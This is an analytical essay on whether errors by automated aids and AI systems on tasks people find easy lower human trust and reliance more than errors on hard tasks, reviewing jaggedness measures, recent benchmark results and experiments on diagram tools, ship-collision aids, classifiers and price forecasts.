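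Suppose the analyst judges 80% of photographs correctly on her own and her aid judges 70% correctly. If she knows only those averages, she should ignore the aid. But suppose the aid is right about 98% of photographs taken from aircraft and 42% of those taken from satellites, and she sees equal numbers of each. If she knows this, she can follow the aid on the aircraft photographs, judge the satellite ones herself, and get 89% right overall. Even if the aid fails on satellite photographs that she finds easy, those errors don't lower her accuracy once she knows to ignore the aid on satellite photographs.

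*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, applies the same reasoning to AI systems. A system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people cannot infer how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

### Jagged capability

An AI system has jagged capability if it fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at tasks they find difficult. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. They compare the system with people on each task:

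z = (system's score - average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one vastly superhuman ability does not outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the system's z-scores across the tasks. A system has an index of 0 if it beats people by the same margin on every task or trails them by the same margin on every task.

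Morris and colleagues demonstrate their index with two tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, for an index of 0.91. The newer model was better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved most on the puzzles, where the older model was weaker. The example is meant only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model.

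A single index would not help an operator much, because two systems with the same index can fail at different things. Morris and colleagues suggest showing users the full profile of strengths and weaknesses, though they admit that this might confuse some people. They expect jaggedness to last but accept that it could be temporary.

### Do AI systems still fail at easy tasks?

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the language models of the time did better on questions that people found easier but still made mistakes on the easiest ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a similar check on later models. The researchers first removed faulty questions from a set of simple tests, because many apparent model errors were really errors in the tests. Almost every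 leading model still got something wrong on almost every test.

Developers have since replaced all those models, and some well-known examples of failures on easy tasks are out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. At least two people without special training solved each one. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described how two leading models failed at them. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory of the game, while GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea but didn't use it. By November, according to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

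Smaller models released in the same period scored under 6%, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. Someone who had learned what AI could do from the largest models would therefore badly overestimate a smaller one.

The clearest remaining failures on easy tasks are visual. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts a Google model's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models' performance at reading analog clocks. The best model read the clocks correctly 50.1% of the time. The United Nations University puts human accuracy at 90.1%.

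*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 problems that require repeated looking, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code solved 24.7% to 50.6%, but often did not detect when the code had gone wrong.

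Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a wide range of visual tasks in September. The model scored below people on visual recognition (77.0 against 98.9) and counting (82.7 against 94.0), but above them on mathematics problems with images (92.5 against 78.7). The researchers preferred tests that models had not yet mastered, so these figures exaggerate how often such a model would fail in ordinary use.

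*DynaPix* (2026) describes a test of predicting how a moving scene will look later, in which the order of difficulty for models was the reverse of that for people. People did best when the question specified how much time would pass. Their majority answers to these questions were correct 83.3% of the time, while the best model scored 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Models did much better on questions about the moment of a particular event, which people found hardest. Only three people took part, and they judged 59 items in all, so the human figure is approximate.

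Leading systems in 2026 do still fail at things people find easy, then, although the list of such things can change within months.

### Errors on simple and complex diagrams

In their diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues tested how people react to such failures. The 577 participants, all US adults, saw the AI tool fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of its ten demonstrations, always on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Before seeing each result, they guessed whether the tool would succeed, earning $0.10 for each correct guess. They then saw a summary of the tool's performance.

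Next, they bid for the tool's help with eight new diagrams. If they won, they wrote the tool's instructions themselves, but they saw no results until the study was over.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on difficult ones. This gap, about $0.01 before rounding, was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had also predicted that the gap would widen with several errors, but it did not.

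The researchers predicted that moving errors to easy tasks would reduce use at least as much as adding two more errors, within a margin of $0.05. The test supported this for three easy errors against five difficult ones (p = 0.016) but narrowly missed significance for one against three (p = 0.050). Neither result is much evidence about easiness, because two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so both differences would have been within $0.05 even if easiness had no effect.

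Some other results do suggest that easy errors matter. Participants' ratings of statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" fell more after easy errors than after difficult ones. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-sided test, which is a test for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The statements were also about AI in general, so participants may have thought a little less of AI without becoming less willing to use this tool.

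In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors if the errors were easy. Among participants who saw five easy errors, they also bid $0.09 less than people who often followed AI news and stories. This would make sense if people who know little about AI rely more on human projection, so that a failure on a simple diagram surprises them more.

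This finding is less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but the subgroup's standard error was only $0.02, compared with $0.01 for the whole sample. Each of the six groups had about 96 people, few of whom can have belonged to this subgroup. Such a small standard error would make sense if the analysis treated each person's eight bids as independent observations, which would overstate the evidence.

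### What the missing effect shows

Easiness could still affect use despite the experiment's result. Given the standard error, the true difference between easy and difficult errors could plausibly be as large as 3 cents, about the same as the effect of two extra errors by the tool.

Bids were also a blunt measure that could easily miss small differences. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a bid of $0.27 implies a 54% chance of success and a bid of $0.21 implies 42%. The group that bid $0.27 had seen the tool succeed in 90% of the demonstrations, and the group that bid $0.21 had seen it succeed in 50%. The implied chances of success therefore differed by only 12 points, although the observed success rates differed by 40. Some participants probably disliked the risk, and others may have doubted their own ability to write good instructions.

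Averaging the bids may also have hidden an effect. Two of the eight new diagrams were fairly easy, four were of medium difficulty and two were harder. Participants who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should have bid less for the easy ones and more for the hard ones, and these changes could cancel out in the average. The comparison therefore cannot show whether easy errors made people less willing to use the tool on difficult tasks, the effect found in 2006.

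Participants also watched a demonstration of the tool rather than using it on their own diagrams. An operator may react more strongly to an obvious error in her own work than to one in a demonstration.

### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two properties of a tool's successes and failures. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. They give the calculator as an example of a machine with both. It is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else, but this surprises nobody, and people rely on calculators without hesitation.

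Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because a user whose expectations are correct needs only a few observations to confirm them. But a user can reach clarity without alignment, through long experience or because the pattern is obvious. In the diagram experiment, a tool that failed on the simplest diagrams was less aligned with expectations than one that failed on the most complex. Anthis and colleagues think the two patterns were about equally clear, which would explain why people bid about the same amount for each tool.

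They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment varied the clarity of the pattern only indirectly, through the number of errors. A single random error has a 1 in 10 chance of falling on the simplest of ten diagrams, so it is poor evidence of a pattern. Five random errors have only a 1 in 252 chance of falling on the five simplest. If clarity reduces the harm from easy errors, the gap between easy and difficult errors should shrink as errors accumulate. The gap was $0.02 after one error and $0.01 after several, but with a standard error of $0.03, this change neither supports nor undermines the explanation.

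The experiment also made the patterns unusually easy to spot. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, so all the errors came close together. The researchers chose that order partly to help people detect them, and chatbot users don't get that help.

The 2006 results fit poorly with this view. In the first experiment by Madhavan and colleagues, the aid missed targets only on easy trials, which is as regular a pattern as the diagram tool's, yet participants disagreed with the aid more on difficult trials. A defender of the view can reply that the pattern was regular but not clear, because participants had to infer it from the errors they happened to notice. That is plausible, but it means that a regular pattern preserves trust only if somebody points it out or the task makes it obvious.

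Anthis and colleagues propose a better test. Some tools would fail on easy or difficult diagrams, and others would fail at random or because of something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels. Some participants would also receive a description of the pattern. The researchers expect an obscure pattern to reduce use of the tool more than errors on easy diagrams do.

### A ship collision aid that failed on difficult problems

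Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people more chance to learn from experience. In their second experiment, 56 psychology students steered a simulated ship to avoid another vessel, with advice from an aid called Caskade. After each of the 40 scenarios, they received a score based on safety, efficiency and whether they had followed the rules of navigation.

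In 32 of the scenarios, participants had to turn left or right. Pharmer and colleagues graded the difficulty of these scenarios by how close the ships would come if nobody steered, because a closer pass made it harder to see which turn was safer. Caskade was wrong more often on the difficult scenarios, as a real aid probably would be.

| Scenarios | Number | Caskade's advice was wrong | Participants followed the advice |
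|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 0% | 80.6% |
| Moderate | 11 | 27% | 73.4% |
| Difficult | 12 | 41% | 64.3% |

Pharmer and colleagues had expected the reverse, because people should need an aid more when a problem is difficult. They infer that participants learned from the feedback where Caskade was unreliable, trusted it less on those problems and so followed it less. If they are right, participants came to distrust Caskade only on the kind of problem where it made errors, not as a whole. This supports the idea that operators can learn a pattern of errors and act on it.

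Trust is the least supported part of that explanation. Participants rated their trust only at the end and only for Caskade as a whole, so it is unknown whether they trusted it less on difficult problems. Reliance may also have fallen partly because participants recognised individual pieces of bad advice. They followed 56.6% of Caskade's wrong recommendations and 75.3% of its right ones. If those rates had applied at every level of difficulty, reliance would still have dropped from about 75% on easy problems to 68% on difficult ones, nearly half of the observed fall, because more of the advice on difficult problems was wrong.

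When Caskade was right, participants followed it about as often on moderate problems as on easy ones, even though it had made errors on the moderate ones and none on the easy ones. They followed it significantly less often on difficult problems than on moderate ones. Human projection could also explain some of this drop, since people who expect a machine to fail where they would fail would doubt it on difficult problems from the start. Comparing early scenarios with late ones would help separate what participants learned from what they already assumed.

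Half of the participants also saw a confidence score next to each recommendation, with higher scores for easier problems. Seeing the score made no measurable difference to reliance. It may have added little to what participants had already learned from the feedback. The score also understated how much accuracy varied with difficulty, ranging only from 65% to 80% while Caskade's real accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%.

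Caskade made no errors on easy problems, so the experiment cannot show whether errors on easy problems do more harm than errors on difficult ones. Most people would also expect this pattern. A version that failed on easy problems and gave perfect advice on difficult ones would be a much stronger test of whether people can learn an unexpected pattern. The closest evidence comes from Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, in which people learned from 60 rounds of feedback that a machine did equally well on easy and difficult questions.

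### Can users learn where current AI systems fail?

In both the diagram and the ship experiments, the researchers decided where the errors would fall and tied them to something participants could see. Errors in real AI systems are harder to predict, partly because the same system may succeed and fail at the same task. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes a November 2026 test in which AI agents handled emails, calendars and receipts. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Some failures were more regular. Agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time, which a parent could learn to watch for.

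Small changes in wording can also matter. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports how often models obeyed instructions about how many words to write. When the models had to succeed consistently across slightly different versions of the same request, GPT-5's success rate fell from 96.0% to 88.0%, and the rate for a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

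Researchers at Anthropic separated the errors of reasoning models into a systematic part and an incoherent part, which varies from one attempt to the next. As tasks got harder and the models reasoned for longer, the incoherent part made up a growing share of the errors. Users are unlikely to learn a pattern in incoherent errors.

Other errors have stable causes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traced many of a small neural network's failures to particular gaps in what it had learned, and its mistakes clustered near the boundaries between categories. But the researchers found this by examining the inside of the network, which a user can't do. Even experts may find no pattern in the outputs alone. *The Shared Word* found no single reason why GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the Dutch puzzles that people had failed to solve.

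Models give little help in locating their own weaknesses. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to how often they succeeded.

What a user learns about one model may partly apply to others. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people about which word puzzles were difficult, although it measured the two kinds of agreement somewhat differently. The models almost always missed a few words that most people found, such as "data" and "papa".

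However, changing an AI system's settings can make such expectations wrong. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), AI systems read the same eye charts in a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode. Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 96.6% in the slower mode, while GPT's fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. The software around a model also affects its performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software preserved more of its earlier reasoning.

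An update can also make users' knowledge of a system's errors obsolete. *ManipScope* (2026) tested models on simple robot tasks, with five attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra moved a cup onto a pad four times, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, managed it only once. The newer model placed a phone to the right of a laptop five times, and the older model did so four times. Five attempts are too few to be sure of any one change, but a user who had learned to trust the older model with cups would have reason to check the newer one. Operators have a much better chance of learning where an aid fails if it does one job and seldom changes.

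## Noticing or inference: what experiments and remedies show

Operators who know where an aid fails have little reason to care whether its errors occur on easy tasks. Most operators don't know this, and the right remedy for them depends on why errors on easy tasks reduce trust. If operators lose trust only because they notice these errors more readily, those who also learned of the errors on difficult tasks would judge both kinds alike. If they lose trust because of what an error on an easy task implies about the machine, they need a reason to think that it implies less.

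### What each explanation predicts

The two aids described earlier each make ten errors in 100 photographs, aid A on clear ones and aid B on blurred ones. An analyst who isn't told the right answers estimates A's accuracy at 91% and B's at 97%. Suppose a colleague then points out every error to her. If she trusted A less only because she noticed more of its errors, she will now put both aids at 90% and trust them equally. If she also judges ability by which photographs an aid gets wrong, she will still expect less of A on new and harder work, because an aid that misses trucks in full sun seems unlikely to do other tasks well.

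The explanations also disagree about what happens when an operator learns of another cause for an error. In the earlier example of an able and a weak machine, one failure on an easy task cut the chance that the machine was able from 50% to 6%. Suppose the operator then hears that the camera lens was dirty that morning, and that a dirty lens makes any machine fail on half the tasks it would otherwise get right. An able machine would have failed 51% of easy tasks that morning and a weak one 65%, so the chance that the machine is able is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.65), or 44%. Once the lens is clean, she should expect the machine to get 43% of difficult tasks right, which is close to the 45% she expected at the start and well above the 32% she would expect without knowing about the lens.

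She noticed the error just as clearly either way. If noticing alone caused the damage, hearing about the lens should not help and might even hurt by reminding her of the failure.

Both causes may be at work, of course. Revealing every error would then narrow the gap between easy and difficult errors without closing it.

### A classifier whose mistakes nobody pointed out

Papenmeier and colleagues studied people who had to find the errors themselves, without feedback. Participants saw 30 sentences about jackets and laptops in random order, each with a label, and said whether the label was correct. At the end, they estimated how many of the 30 labels had been right. Forty-five people judged each of the three faulty classifiers, and another 45 judged a classifier that labelled the same sentences perfectly.

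| Where the classifier's eight mistakes fell | Labels participants accepted | Accuracy participants estimated | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% | 73% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% | 73% |
| No mistakes | 89% | 82% | 100% |

The three estimates for the faulty classifiers all differed significantly. When participants rated performance on a scale from 1 to 7, however, the classifiers with easy and difficult mistakes received similar scores (5.29 and 5.49), and only the classifier with impossible mistakes scored clearly higher.

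Whether participants noticed the mistakes explains most of this. They caught almost all the mistakes on easy sentences, accepting 21% of the labels when 20% were right. On the impossible sentences, 20% of the labels were again right, but participants accepted 67%. Some said they had answered "yes" whenever they were in doubt.

They also held their own doubts against the classifier. The perfect one got an estimate of only 82%, compared with 95% from a further group who saw nothing but easy sentences. (Two attention checks that told people to answer "no" may account for some of the missing 5%.)

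Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people also remember obvious mistakes more readily and so give them more weight in the final estimate of accuracy, but their figures don't support this. Compared with the perfect classifier, easy mistakes lowered the share of labels that people accepted by 25 percentage points, but lowered estimated accuracy by only 16. If obvious mistakes had carried extra weight, the estimate should have fallen further than acceptance did. However, people may avoid extreme answers when they guess at a count, which could hide some extra weight.

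The same data can be used to check the most important finding from 2006, that distrust spread to the difficult trials. The classifier with easy mistakes and the one with impossible mistakes both labelled all ten difficult sentences correctly, and participants accepted 91% of these labels from the first and 90% from the second. On the impossible sentences, they accepted 80% of the correct labels from the classifier with easy mistakes and 78% from the one with difficult mistakes. People who had seen eight obvious mistakes were no less willing to accept a doubtful label, although groups of 45 are too small to rule out a drop of about 4 points.

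This is weaker evidence against inference than it may seem. Papenmeier and colleagues did not tell participants who or what had produced the labels, so participants had no particular machine whose ability they could judge. They were also marking somebody else's answers and faced no consequences for being wrong, whereas the participants in 2006 were using an aid to find targets.

However, participants' comments show human projection. When asked why some sentences had the wrong label, they blamed vague wording, features that jackets and laptops share, and missing context, the same things that had made the task hard for them.

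### Forecasts with the right answer shown

Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, made sure that all participants knew about the system's error. In their second study, 657 people forecast prices for 12 rounds. In each round, they saw ten weeks of closing prices for an unnamed asset, made a forecast, and could change it after seeing the system's forecast. They rated their confidence in the system from 0 to 100 and learned the actual price. The system's forecasts were nearly perfect except in the sixth round, when its forecast was off by almost 20%.

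Half of the participants forecast stocks and half forecast cryptocurrencies. All read that cryptocurrency prices are much less stable, which was meant to make forecasting them seem harder.

After the error, trust averaged 66.6 for cryptocurrencies and 63.2 for stocks (p = 0.027). The difference remained when Candrian and Scherer adjusted for trust in the round before the error. Participants had seen the true price, so neither group could have missed the error more often than the other.

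Candrian and Scherer explain the result with attribution theory, which the psychologist Weiner developed to describe how people judge one another. After a bad outcome, people ask whether the person responsible could have controlled its cause, and whether the cause is likely to persist. When a task is difficult, people blame the failure partly on the task, which is an outside cause. They then infer less about whoever failed and are less likely to expect another failure.

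This is close to Dreyfuss and Raux's argument, but in attribution theory it also matters whether the cause of the error persists. An operator might forgive even an error on an easy task if she thinks the cause is gone.

The evidence for this account is weak, partly because Candrian and Scherer used real prices, so the two groups saw different price data. If a stock has moved by 2% a week, a forecast that is wrong by 20% looks absurd, while the same error may look ordinary for a cryptocurrency that often moves by 15%. Trust may therefore have fallen further for stocks because the error was more conspicuous, which would make salience the cause after all. Because of this problem, Candrian and Scherer analysed the recovery of trust separately for each domain, but they still compared trust after the error directly between the two.

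They also did not ask participants in this study what they blamed for the error. They had asked this in their first study, in which 286 people predicted students' grades with help from a system that made one large error. Participants who found the task harder thought the system had less control over the error. Those who thought it had less control considered a repeat less likely, and those who considered a repeat less likely were more satisfied. Each link was statistically significant, but multiplying the three coefficients gives an effect of about 0.003 on satisfaction for each extra point of perceived difficulty. Participants may have reasoned this way, but it made almost no difference to their satisfaction with the system.

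Few people could forecast a share price to within 1% on their own, so the stock error was not an error on an easy task in the usual sense. The study compared a difficult task with a more difficult one, which may have made the gap smaller than it would be if the easier task were as simple as spotting a truck in full sun.

The gap was 3.3 points out of 100. It was about 5 points for ChatGPT in the school mathematics experiment, where everyone also learned the result, and Anthis and colleagues found no significant gap in bids. In Papenmeier and colleagues' study, participants had to find the errors themselves, and the gap was 7 points between easy and difficult mistakes and 12 between easy and impossible ones. These measures are too different to compare exactly, but noticing probably causes more of the harm, while inference seems to add a smaller amount, and not in every experiment.

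### The same error from different machines

Noticing cannot explain why a single visible error lowers trust in some machines more than in others. In all their studies, Candrian and Scherer told half of the participants that the forecasts came from an "algorithmic" system that followed fixed rules, and the other half that the same forecasts came from an "AI" system that learned from data. After the error in the grades study, trust averaged 57 for the algorithmic system and 67 for the AI. In the price study, the averages were 63 and 67, and the difference remained after adjustment for earlier trust.

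Participants in the grades study thought the algorithmic system was more likely to repeat its error, and this belief partly explained their lower satisfaction. They evidently drew conclusions from the error and what they knew about the machine. Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" description likewise made people less inclined to judge a machine as generally good or bad.

How the system is described may also affect how much task difficulty matters. Trust after the error was 6.0 points higher for cryptocurrencies than for stocks when the system was described as algorithmic, but only 1.2 points higher when it was described as an AI. If this contrast is real, people may care less about whether the task was easy when they think the machine can learn from its error. But the contrast was not statistically significant (p = 0.122), so it is only a suggestion for further research.

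In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), participants took part in a simulated search of an office building with teammates they believed to be humans or robots. After a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if they thought it was human.

This fits the inference account better than the idea that people demand perfection from machines, which would predict the opposite. A task that is easy for people must be easy for a competent human teammate but might still be hard for a robot, so the error is stronger evidence against the human. In the school mathematics experiment, too, the easiness of a failed question mattered more for people than for ChatGPT.

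### Telling people why an aid errs

The oldest test of explanation as a remedy is in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University. Using an automated aid, the students judged whether each slide of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance.

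An explanation does not hide errors, so noticing alone does not easily account for this result. It suggests that errors do less harm when people have another way to interpret them. But the studies did not compare explanations for easy and difficult errors, so they don't show that an explanation removes the extra harm of easy ones.

The explanation also increased trust and reliance when the aid did not deserve them. Knowing why an aid makes errors changes what each error implies, but it doesn't make the errors rarer. The operator with the dirty lens was right to trust her aid again because somebody had cleaned the lens. If dense foliage always confuses an aid, knowing this gives her no reason to trust it more among trees. She should use the information to decide which slides to check. The students seem to have treated the explanation at least partly as an excuse for the errors, and a remedy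 for disuse then led them to misuse the aid.

In their third study, Candrian and Scherer tested whether explaining a single error affects trust. The 561 participants forecast stock prices as before, and half of them read a short explanation immediately after the error in the sixth round. The explanation had no significant effect on trust straight after the error (p = 0.889). This is a problem for the inference account, because a good explanation should reduce the loss of trust immediately.

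The explanation did speed up the recovery of trust, but only for the system described as algorithmic. Trust in that system rose by about 1.7 points a round with an explanation and 0.9 without one, a difference of about 4 points over the five rounds from the seventh to the twelfth. Trust in the system described as AI rose by about 1.2 points a round with or without an explanation.

Candrian and Scherer argue that people already expected a learning system to correct itself, so they learned nothing new from the explanation. This interpretation is reasonable, but the difference between the two systems was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Participants also saw nearly perfect forecasts in every later round. An explanation might help less when an aid keeps making errors, or might do more harm by encouraging people to excuse them.

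The cause given in an explanation may also matter. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked people to decide whether to close a school because of snow, using forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable. The forecasts failed because weather is hard to predict in one experiment (208 participants) and because the software miscalculated in the other (163 participants). Short reasoned that people might forgive the first kind of failure more readily, much as attribution theory implies.

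Participants reported high trust in the forecasts overall. Because the two causes were tested in separate experiments, any difference between their effects could also reflect differences between the samples. Some participants saw the raw data behind the forecasts, and in the second experiment they could use these data to spot a miscalculation. The data tended to help most when the forecasts were less reliable. Unlike a general explanation of why forecasts fail, raw data let operators check each forecast.

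Short also describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) of studies that made automation more transparent by explaining how it worked, showing its confidence or displaying its data. Greater transparency had a larger effect on trust when the automation failed (1.12) than in routine use (0.72). It also increased reliance more during failures (0.92) than in routine use (0.22), but it reduced people's errors less (0.44 during failures and 1.02 in routine use). Some of the extra reliance during failures may therefore have been unwarranted, as it was in the camouflage studies, though the figures combine many tasks and several kinds of transparency.

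Trust ratings alone are not enough to tell whether an explanation helps. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies published from 2023 to mid-2025 on how design affects trust in AI. In 24 of them, researchers measured trust only by asking participants about it.

### The price of inconspicuous errors

If errors reduce trust mainly because people notice them, designers could protect trust by making errors harder to notice. Papenmeier and colleagues discuss a version of this idea in which developers weight each training example by how much a mistake on it would lower users' estimates of accuracy, so that the classifier learns to avoid the mistakes that look worst. They warn that this could lead users to overestimate the classifier and rely on it too much.

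The three faulty classifiers were equally accurate, but the acceptance rates imply that people gave the most correct answers with the one they rated lowest, which made easy mistakes. They corrected nearly all of its mistakes, so they were right about roughly 90% of the sentences. People who judged the other two were right about 81% at most, because on average they accepted at least 3.8 of the eight difficult mistakes or at least 4.7 of the eight impossible ones.

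That advantage would have shrunk or disappeared if people had also started rejecting correct labels on the harder sentences, as participants in the 2006 study did with correct advice.

A designer who moves errors from easy tasks to difficult ones therefore gains operators' trust, but operators miss more errors. Explanations can keep errors visible while limiting what operators conclude from them, provided that operators learn which cases to doubt and whether the cause persists. Adding information alone may not be enough, since the confidence scores in the ship experiment made no measurable difference to reliance.

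### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would independently vary whether an aid errs on easy or difficult tasks and whether participants learn about all of its errors. The closest experiment is Pescetelli and Yeung's small study of advice about dots. It favours the noticing explanation, because people who got feedback did not trust an adviser less for making errors on easy tasks. However, it did not test whether distrust spread from easy tasks to difficult ones.

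Simply adding full feedback to the 2006 design would create a problem, because participants would see the aid's successes as well as its errors. An aid that errs only on easy trials is perfect on difficult ones, so participants might trust it on difficult trials because they had seen it do well on them, even if each easy error had made them doubt its ability.

An experiment with two phases would avoid this. In the first, participants would work on easy and moderately difficult photographs. The aid would make the same number of errors for every group, but on different kinds of photograph. The researchers would tell half of each group about every error. In the second phase, everyone would work on new, very difficult photographs, with identical advice and no feedback. The researchers would record how many of the earlier errors participants had noticed, how well they expected the aid to do on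 the new photographs, and how often they followed its advice.

If noticing is the only cause, errors on easy tasks should reduce reliance more than errors on difficult tasks in the groups that had to find the errors themselves, but both kinds should reduce it equally in the groups that learned about every error. A gap among the fully informed participants would be evidence of inference. Another group could learn that a temporary fault, since repaired, had caused the errors. If inference causes the remaining gap, learning about the repair should close most of it.

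Such an experiment would need many participants. Trust ratings in Candrian and Scherer's price study had a standard deviation of about 20 points, judging from the tests they report. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.3 points, researchers would need about 560 people in each of the two fully informed groups. To detect whether feedback had narrowed the gap by the same amount, they would need about 1,100 in each of four groups. Adjusting for trust measured before the errors would reduce these numbers.

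## When lost trust lowers performance

Whether errors on easy tasks lower overall performance more than errors on difficult tasks depends on how much good advice an operator rejects after seeing the aid fail at something easy. Simple arithmetic gives the amount at which easy-task errors become more harmful.

### Counting correct answers

Suppose an analyst judges 100 photographs, 60 easy and 40 difficult. Working alone, she gets 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the difficult ones right, a total of 82.8 photographs. She can use either of two aids that each make ten errors. Aid D errs only on difficult photographs and aid E only on easy ones. With either aid, she judges the easy photographs herself and gets 58.8 of them right.

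If she follows aid D on the 40 difficult photographs, she gets 30 right, for a total of 88.8. Aid E is right about all 40, so following it on those photographs brings her total to 98.8. As long as she follows both aids on difficult photographs, ten errors on those photographs lower her total by ten, and ten errors on easy ones don't affect it.

The easy errors may put her off aid E, though. Say she ignores it on a share r of the difficult photographs and judges those herself. She then gets 60% of them right instead of 100%, and her total becomes

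98.8 - 16r

This is lower than 88.8 only if r is more than 0.625, which means she ignores the aid on more than 25 of the 40 difficult photographs. Following a wrong recommendation loses her one correct answer, while ignoring a right one loses her only 0.4 of an answer on average, because she often gets the photograph right anyway. An error on an easy photograph therefore has to make her ignore 2.5 right recommendations to do as much harm as an error on a difficult photograph that she follows.

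The threshold changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Correct with aid D | Correct with aid E | Easy errors cost more if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 88.8 | 98.8 - 16r | 0.625 |
| Alone, she gets 70% of difficult photographs right | 88.8 | 98.8 - 12r | 0.83 |
| Four of aid E's easy errors mislead her | 88.8 | 94.8 - 16r | 0.375 |
| She ignores aid D on 36% of difficult photographs | 86.6 | 98.8 - 16r | 0.76 |

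The better she is at difficult photographs, the less she loses by ignoring aid E. Once she can get 75% of them right alone, she is as good as aid D and does no worse by ignoring aid E completely than by following aid D.

Easy errors that she fails to catch lower the threshold because they lead directly to wrong answers. But an error she doesn't notice should not reduce her trust, so r will probably be lower too.

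The last row allows for distrust of aid D. The 36% figure comes from the ship collision experiment, where the aid made most of its errors on difficult problems and participants rejected that share of its advice on them. If she ignores both aids equally often, she never does worse with aid E than with aid D. Errors on easy problems can therefore lower her performance more than errors on difficult ones only if they make her distrust the aid more.

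The calculation also assumes that she ignores aid E at random, but she is more likely to ignore it when she is fairly sure of her own answer. If she ignores it on half of the difficult photographs and gets 80% of those right, she loses four correct answers instead of eight.

Participants in the 2006 experiments performed worse with aids that made errors on easy tasks. If their task had matched the first row of the table, they would have had to ignore the aid on most difficult trials for this to happen. A different mix of tasks or unequal numbers of errors would lower the share of difficult trials required.

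### Is distrust ever that strong?

Most experiments on easy errors report ratings of trust, but a fall in trust cannot be converted directly into a value of r. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that had measured both trust and dependence (their term for reliance) and examined the relationship in two ways.

The first approach was to ask whether people who trust an aid more also rely on it more. The average correlation was low, and Pharmer and colleagues report that it was not significant. An early version of their review, Patton's *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), gives a weighted average of 0.15, which means trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual results ranged from -0.23, in an experiment with 18 people, to 0.71, in one with six. Pharmer and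 colleagues found higher correlations in their own ship experiments, between 0.45 and 0.67.

These correlations are weak evidence of what happens when one operator loses trust. People use rating scales differently, so someone who rates her trust at 6 out of 10 may rely on an aid as much as someone who rates hers at 8. The first person's reliance could still fall if her rating dropped to 3.

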